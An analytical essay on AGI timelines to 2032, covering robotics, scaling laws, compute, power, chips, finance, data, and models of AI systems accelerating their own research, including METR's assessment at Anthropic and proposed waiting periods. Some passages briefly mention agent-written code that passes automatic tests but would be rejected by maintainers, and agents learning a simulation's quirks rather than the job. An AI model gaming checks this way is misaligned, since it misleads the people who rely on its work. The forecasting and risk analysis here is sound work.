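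RT-2 succeeded on 62% of tasks with objects, backgrounds or surroundings that were missing from its robot training data. Its predecessor, which lacked the web training, succeeded on 32%. The difference is direct evidence that knowledge from text and pictures carries over to physical work, which is unexpected if LeCun's argument is right. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a later model of this kind, π0.5, cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Its performance improved with the number of homes in the training data, and after about a hundred it came close to that of a model trained in the test home.

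Octo's poor results against V-JEPA 2 are weak evidence about this approach, because Octo is a small model that was not built on an LLM. These success rates also date from 2023 and 2025, so they are at best a lower limit for the robots of December 2026, and they come from short tasks. A robot that handles each object correctly 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of clearing twenty objects from a table without a mistake. If it can retry once after each failure, the chance rises to 44%, but some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be retried.

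Zidan and colleagues relate such difficulties to Moravec's paradox, which holds that chess is easier for machines than the movements a small child makes without effort. The contrast has grown in 2026, as LLMs solve research-level mathematics problems while folding laundry is still a research goal for robots.

### If AGI has to include physical work

Most of the definitions in the first section leave out physical skill, and so does the working standard. OpenAI's charter is less clear because it refers to economically valuable work, much of which is physical. Older and more popular tests often require a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. One criterion in a long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus is that the system can assemble a detailed model car from its parts.

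Under the cognitive standard, LeCun's criticism is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. LLMs already do much office, software and mathematical work without a good model of how cups fall. Some desk work requires physical understanding, such as designing a machine part or judging from a video why an assembly line jams, so LLMs probably can't do "virtually all cognitive tasks" without better spatial and physical reasoning. But developers could improve that reasoning by training on more video or attaching an encoder like V-JEPA 2's, and neither requires a new core. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that larger world models alone would reproduce human thought, because people also reason about causes and other minds.

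If AGI must also do the work of nurses, plumbers and cooks, the deadline of the end of 2032 looks much harder to meet. Developers can copy a software agent a million times on the day they finish it, but somebody has to build, sell and maintain each robot. Robots also collect physical experience only in real time, although they can do some of their practice in simulators like those made with Atlas. They would also need hands good enough for the work, which a better world model doesn't provide. Cognitive AGI could speed up the design of robots and their software, but if it arrived in 2030, it would have only two years to do so.

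## Compute, data and money available by 2032

Cognitive AGI depends on physical resources, above all chips and electricity. The scaling-only answer relies on developers being able to keep increasing compute, the number of calculations they put into training, for most of the next six years. The extension and replacement answers require less growth, but developers would still have to test a new kind of memory or a new core design on large models.

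### What scaling laws predict

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted one formula to their pretraining losses:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is that from having too little text. Training takes about $6ND$ calculations.

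Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E=1.69$, $A=406$, $B=411$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would take 100 times the compute and lower the loss to 1.81. That halves the part of the loss above $E$ and lowers the model's perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. A later reanalysis got somewhat different constants, so these figures are only illustrative, but it is well established that steady gains require ever larger increases in compute.

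A lower loss doesn't show which abilities have improved, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Most of the tokens in a proof are routine. A model could get slightly better at all of them, or much better at the one in a thousand where the proof needs an idea, and the average might fall by the same amount. Small gains can also produce a sudden jump in the success rate on long tasks, because errors compound. Raising the accuracy of each token from 95% to 99% raises the chance of getting 100 in a row right from 0.6% to 37%.

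The formula also has no term for learning after release, so it gives no reason to expect extra compute alone to raise GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage.

### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute, so most of that growth comes from spending more money.

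The fivefold figure relies heavily on older models, because the leading companies now keep such numbers secret. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about $5\times10^{26}$ calculations. Other measures show slightly slower growth, so fourfold a year is a reasonable round estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* calculates 3.55-fold a year for the largest training systems.

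Developers also learn to get the same results from less compute, but estimates of this algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year at a fixed model size and amount of data, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold. The MIRI estimate measures how much less compute later models need to match a level that has already been reached. This is easier than going beyond that level, because a developer can train a small model on a better model's answers. Because there is no AGI to copy, the lower estimates are more relevant to AGI.

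Algorithmic progress may depend on compute. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. According to a summary by their group, MIT FutureTech, most of the gain came from innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

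### What six years of growth would buy

If training compute grows fourfold a year, it will be about 4,100 times larger after six years ($4^6$). At fivefold a year, it would be about 15,600 times larger. The table compares the fourfold case with two cases in which growth slows at the end of 2029. In the slowest case, spending stops growing and compute increases only because chips improve, by about 1.5-fold a year.

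| Growth in training compute | Total after six years | Hundredfold jumps | Share of the loss above $E$ that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year throughout | 4,096× | 1.8 | 29% |
| Fourfold for three years, then twofold | 512× | 1.4 | 39% |
| Fourfold for three years, then 1.5-fold | 216× | 1.2 | 45% |

Ord points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before, so the third column counts in hundredfold jumps. One such jump separates GPT-3, which could write fluent paragraphs, from GPT-4, which passed a simulated bar exam.

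In the slowest case, developers have only 5% of the compute they would otherwise have in 2032, but they still get about two-thirds as many hundredfold jumps. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year would add 1.4 jumps in all three cases, or 0.6 at Gundlach's lower rate. The scaling-only answer therefore rests on roughly two to three more jumps by 2032, which is a large increase but smaller than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

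### Electricity and chips

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined four limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delay as signals pass through a network and between chips). They concluded that training runs of $2\times10^{29}$ calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's total, a level that fourfold growth a year from Grok 4's release would reach in late 2029. Their result supports the first three years of the table, but not growth at the same pace in the last three.

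If compute keeps growing at this pace, it will soon require an implausible amount of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. To keep quadrupling its compute every year, it would have to roughly triple its power, with more efficient chips supplying the rest. If it has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, it would need about 324 at the end of 2030. The whole United States uses about 490 on average. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, less than half of what OpenAI alone would need on this path.

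Long construction times add to the problem. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that wants one in 2030 has to commit the money in 2028, before it sees the models of 2029. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expect such delays to slow the growth of compute.

Chip supply limits how long the leading AI companies can keep growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the computing power then in operation. They have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing power, which can't continue for long. If two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power each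 year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

Chipmakers are expanding. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Memory could also run short. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

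AI companies also need the same chips for training and for serving users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because nobody knows how large the models behind it are. If it is even nearly right, companies will lose more and more sales for each chip they reserve for training.

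### Money

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's output. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion before it opens. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers are using most of the world's AI compute, fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, more than a quarter of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

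Investors are still willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's new computing capacity, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows $34.5 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The chip supplier, Broadcom, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection, which is also repaid last. Neither rate suggests that lenders are panicking, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026.

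Finance therefore looks unlikely to be the first limit over the next year or two. It becomes a more serious constraint towards 2030, because the five largest builders of data centres already spend nearly all the cash their businesses generate on building them. Lenders would have to fund any further growth, and they can cut that funding quickly.

### Text, synthetic data and practice environments

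Epoch AI estimates the stock of good human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* (2026). Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Under the scaling formula, developers get the most from extra compute by increasing weights and text at about the same rate, so 4,096 times the compute calls for 64 times the text. Sixty-four times Qwen3's text is about 2,300 trillion tokens, almost eight times the estimated stock.

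Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained on the same text up to four times learns almost as much as it would from new text. Repetition would therefore stretch the stock to about 1,200 trillion tokens, which is still too little for the fastest case but more than enough for the slowest, which needs about 530 trillion. If the text ran out, larger models would still improve, but the third term of the formula would stop falling. With 300 trillion tokens, it stays at 0.036, a little over half its value for Qwen3, however many weights a model has.

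Developers can also have models write new training text. But a model trained on its own output can learn its own mistakes, and Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that quality collapses when each generation of models trains mostly on unfiltered text from the last. Synthetic data works better when something outside the model selects it. If a proof checker accepts one attempt in a hundred, the next model can train on a proof that the first one couldn't reliably produce. Because it depends on such checks, good synthetic data is most plentiful in mathematics and programming, where models are already strongest.

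Reinforcement-learning environments are practice tasks with automatic checks in which models learn to act. They supply data on what happens after a wrong click or a failed test, which is rare on the internet. The main limit is the work of building them. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. That is affordable next to the company's compute bill, now close to $40 billion a year, so a lack of money won't stop developers from building many more. But more money doesn't solve the problem of grading work such as negotiation or management.

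### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Ord made the strongest numerical case against further scaling in November 2025. He starts from two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more compute for thinking raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The curve for o3, o1's successor, had about the same slope.

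A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is therefore worth about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Ord combines this with two older estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more thinking. Together, these imply that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining.

Companies have nevertheless made large gains cheaply, because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning takes a fraction $r$ of the compute used for pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by

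$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

At $r=0.01$, a tenfold increase in $r$ raises the total by 9%. At $r=1$, which xAI suggested it had reached with Grok 4, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold, and at higher values almost tenfold. Ord calculates that another millionfold increase would require five years of the world's electricity and five new data centres for every chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 and then an end to cheap gains. Companies would then have to rely on longer thinking, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

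The arithmetic is right, but some of the premises are weak. The slopes come from one company's results on one kind of competition. One of the two estimates that link training to thinking comes from experiments with a board game. Ord himself calls the millionfold figure an educated guess, and he assumes that the training method stays as inefficient as it was in 2024 and 2025.

Progress hasn't slowed as much as Ord's argument might suggest. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is a gain of about 14 points a year since o3, the same as the average since reasoning models began. The index alone doesn't refute Ord, because he allowed for another jump or two and the newer models' gains may come from better pretraining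 or more thinking.

### Falling prices

Prices are a better test of whether the gains since 2024 came mainly from longer thinking. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If the gains had come mainly from longer thinking, reaching a fixed score would have stayed expensive. At the end of January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

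The rate of decline varies from 7- to 10-fold a year for games and puzzles to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It also slows with time, from 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing about threefold. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI used a similar range in a reply to Ord, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). If a new ability needs 30 times as many tokens, a 13-fold yearly decline cancels the extra cost in about 16 months, and even a fivefold decline does so in just over two years.

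This answers Ord's worry about a permanent burden, but only for abilities that models already have. The newest abilities are always expensive, and training the next model costs more each year. Benchmark prices also leave out the cost of failed attempts and of people checking the work, so the cost of a finished job has probably fallen more slowly. Even so, price would probably delay AGI's usefulness only briefly. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, a system that cost $1,000 an hour in 2030 would cost about $6 an hour in 2032.

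### Why the years before 2030 matter most

If AGI requires some unknown amount of further progress in compute and algorithms, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much progress that year brings. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI will arrive somewhere within the next eight tenfold increases in combined progress, and is equally likely to arrive during each. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, each year brings 1.1 tenfold increases, or about 13% of the range. If compute growth then slows to 1.5-fold, a year covers about 8% of the range, or 5% if algorithmic progress also slows to 1.6-fold.

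A forecaster who reasons this way should put much of the probability of AGI before 2030 and, if it hasn't arrived by then, become noticeably more doubtful that it will arrive soon. This assumes that progress towards AGI depends mainly on inputs such as compute. If the obstacle is a missing idea, such as a good way to learn on the job, the yearly chance of AGI depends more on the number of researchers and experiments, which needn't fall when data centres stop growing. Automated research could also speed up algorithmic progress just as growth in compute slows.

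A slump in AI investment could bring the slowdown forward by several years. The US economy is vulnerable to such a slump because AI-related investment supplied almost 40% of its growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that Epoch AI cites. But the existing chips would remain, and even reduced spending would add to them. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was new at the end of the year. After a year like that, spending the same amount again on better chips would roughly double the stock, and spending half as much would increase it by about half.

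The cause of a slump would matter as much as its size. A slump caused by higher interest rates would delay large training runs but reveal little about AI. If customers stopped paying because agents couldn't do the work, it would be direct evidence that AGI was further away than investors had thought. Either kind of slump would hurt the prospect of reaching AGI by scaling alone the most. The experiments on continual learning used models with at most 27 billion weights, so they cost little compared with a frontier training run, and researchers could run more of them if a slump made chips cheap to rent.

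## AI systems that speed up AI research

Human researchers came up with nearly all the remedies described so far, from memory networks to video predictors, and a limited number of them have time to test such ideas. If AI systems did much of the research, they could invent missing parts such as continual learning themselves. Today's LLMs could then help design an AGI even if they fall short of AGI themselves. Whether this could happen by 2032 depends on how much research AI systems can do and whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

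### What agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000.

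Measures of activity are harder to interpret. OpenAI runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, but this ratio measures running time, not discoveries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*).

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also reports that its engineers now contribute about eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A note by METR (2026) shows how to convert such a figure into a gain in research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then under a standard formula for combining coding with other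 work, eight times the code multiplies their output by $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. If half the code they now produce is padding, the real gain in code is fourfold and their output only doubles.

Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very unlikely if it means that AI helps as much as making every technical employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer models seem to speed programmers up, but nobody has a comparably good measurement of how much.

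There is some evidence about judgement as well as coding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic of how its models and human researchers chose the next step in its own AI research. Claude models from 2025 beat the researchers' choices half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, but it is part of what people mean by research taste.

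### Designs and training methods that machines found

Automated searches were improving the transformer before LLMs could write useful code. In 2021 So and colleagues at Google used a program that made random changes to a transformer's code, trained the variants briefly and made new variants from the best ones. The resulting design, Primer, cut the compute needed to train a model with 500 million weights to a quarter. One of its two main changes was to square the output of a standard function inside each layer. *Recursive self-improvement*, a newsletter essay, lists this among the changes volunteers used to cut the time to train a small GPT-2 model from 45 minutes to 3.

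In later systems, LLMs propose the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, has an LLM rewrite a program, scores the result automatically and builds on the best versions. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that step 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. ASI-Arch, built by Liu and colleagues the same year, designs, codes and tests network layers by itself. It ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 designs that beat existing ones of the same kind, though by small margins and on models with at most a few hundred million weights.

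The largest reported gain comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, which asks it to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A gain of that size in one piece of code can have a much smaller effect on the whole. If the code originally took half of the total time, a 52-fold speed-up makes the whole process only

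$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/52}\approx 1.96$$

times as fast, and no further work on that code could get it past 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model training and progress then slows until it can improve the others.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Most of the examples above fit this comparison, because they save compute on something developers could already do, and a short test shows whether a change worked. None of them gives a model a new ability such as learning on the job. ASI-Arch comes closest to research that would, because it changed how the network stores earlier text.

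### How each improvement can speed up the next

Economists describe research with a simple growth equation. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling $A$ halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, and let $R$ be research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much faster discoveries come when effort increases, $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $c$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of $A$, $c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, which falls as $A$ rises if effort stays the same. If effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows $r=\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as effort, so $r$ measures the return to research.

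Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling $A$ lets those chips run twice as many equally good researchers, so $R$ rises in step with $A$. With $\lambda=1$, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the rest go like this:

| Return to research $r$ | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
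|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | about 510 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 4.9 months | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

When $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates without more chips or human researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. When $r$ is below 1, full automation produces a burst of progress that fades. An AI able to do AI research therefore does not necessarily lead to an explosion, but confidently dismissing one is hard to justify, because a modest error in $r$ changes the estimated timeline from decades to a couple of years.

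Even a return well above 1 may not last. In Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research gets harder as a design approaches its performance limit, so a loop that starts out accelerating eventually slows. A new design can then start another round of acceleration.

### If experiments need chips

Researchers also have to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and the other 90% went into experiments and other training. Suppose research effort depends equally on research labour $N$ and experimental compute $E$:

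$$R=\left(\tfrac12 N^{\rho}+\tfrac12 E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ describes how well one can replace the other. With experimental compute fixed, more AI researchers increase total effort by these amounts:

| Increase in research labour | Thinking can often replace experiments ($\rho=0.5$) | Intermediate case ($\rho\to0$) | Thinking needs experiments ($\rho=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
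| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 266-fold | 32-fold | 2.0-fold |

In the last column, effort can at most double, however many AI researchers a company runs. In the intermediate case, the feedback is half as strong as in the previous table, so $r$ must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate by itself.

The data don't settle which column is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far labour can replace compute. Labour could replace compute in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the leading models.

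Training compute may limit the loop too. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements mainly benefit large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without more compute, and a company with a fixed number of chips would soon stop making progress. But researchers may have found mostly improvements that help large training runs because compute was growing and they needed algorithms that worked at that scale. AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would have a reason to look for improvements that work without more compute.

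### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score from Epoch AI. Without AI's help, algorithms have improved about threefold a year while the inputs to research have also grown about threefold, which gives $r=1$. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple research effort in turn, and that takes about 15% more effort per point. (The 15% is a logarithmic rate; compounded point by point, it is nearer 17%.)

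They then compared this with what Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit from AI was still close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength $s$ of roughly 0.6, where 1 is self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

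This estimate is sensitive to the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. Their paper lists several published figures, and the table applies the same method to each, with growth in research inputs held at threefold a year:

| Algorithmic progress a year | Return $r$ | Gain per ECI point needed | Loop strength at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
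| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (whole development process) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

If the highest estimate is right, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is already self-sustaining. Most of the evidence suggests a weaker loop, though it is probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) concludes that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

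A weaker loop can also speed up progress a great deal. An initial gain leads to a further gain of $s$ times its size, then $s^2$ and so on, which adds up to

$$1+s+s^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-s}$$

At $s=0.5$, feedback eventually doubles the pace of progress, but progress would still slow if outside inputs stopped growing. So a company that is progressing twice as fast as before could be on either side of the threshold.

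### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough outside assessment of this loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave the team free tokens but did not pay them.

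The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

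When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but that unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

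METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI raised that to 1.9 times, a 1.6-fold gain. A feedback loop with a strength of only 0.4 would eventually produce a gain of that size.

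METR's most relevant finding for new designs is that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

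Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are the most important inputs to the growth model. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

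The assessment still showed how close Anthropic's estimate was to a twofold speedup, which the company's public statement had left vague. In August Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

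### Does faster benchmark progress bring AGI closer?

Sceptics can accept the 1.9 figure and still doubt that it is strong evidence about AGI. The index consists of well-specified tasks, and models increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks. Real work often has to meet standards that tests leave out. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

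Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become very good at making models cheaper and better at mathematics while those models remained poor at managing people or learning an unfamiliar job. But they also describe how a narrow system might close this gap while searching for higher benchmark scores, by discovering a more sample-efficient way of learning that updates a model's weights during use. That method would be the missing part of the extension answer, or perhaps the new core of the replacement answer.

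How easily AI could make such a discovery depends on the cost and length of the experiments. A company can test designs for continual learning on small models, so it could run thousands of variants. Testing whether an agent improves over six months in a real job takes six months, however many AI researchers work on it. Simulated jobs would be quicker, but an agent could learn the quirks of the simulation instead of the job. Automated research is therefore likely to help first with the parts of continual learning that can be tested quickly, such as keeping old abilities while adding new facts.

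Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models rather than automated research. Reasoning models are a weaker explanation for METR's result, because the first ones came out in September 2024, early in METR's comparison period, and the old rate already includes much of their effect. Another change in training, unrelated to AI's help, could still explain part of the rise since October 2025. METR's 80% is a guess, and the public evidence can't exclude a much smaller share.

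### What a waiting period would do to the loop

Some of the people running these companies want to slow this feedback loop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version of this wait.

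People and older models would continue the research during the wait. If the new model makes research 20% faster, 60 days with the old one achieve as much as 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by 10 days. If the new model doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days. The delay is therefore small while each model is only slightly better than the last, and grows as the improvements get larger.

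In Burtsev's model, a 60-day wait slows a feedback loop that already sustains itself but does not end it, because the wait does not change the loop's reproduction number. This number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When research is fast, gains multiply by this number once per development cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, a gain grows fourfold in a year. If the wait stretches the cycle to eight months, the gain grows 2.8-fold in a year.

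In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a detailed model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because every new generation has to wait again, but they are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said would greatly reduce the risk.

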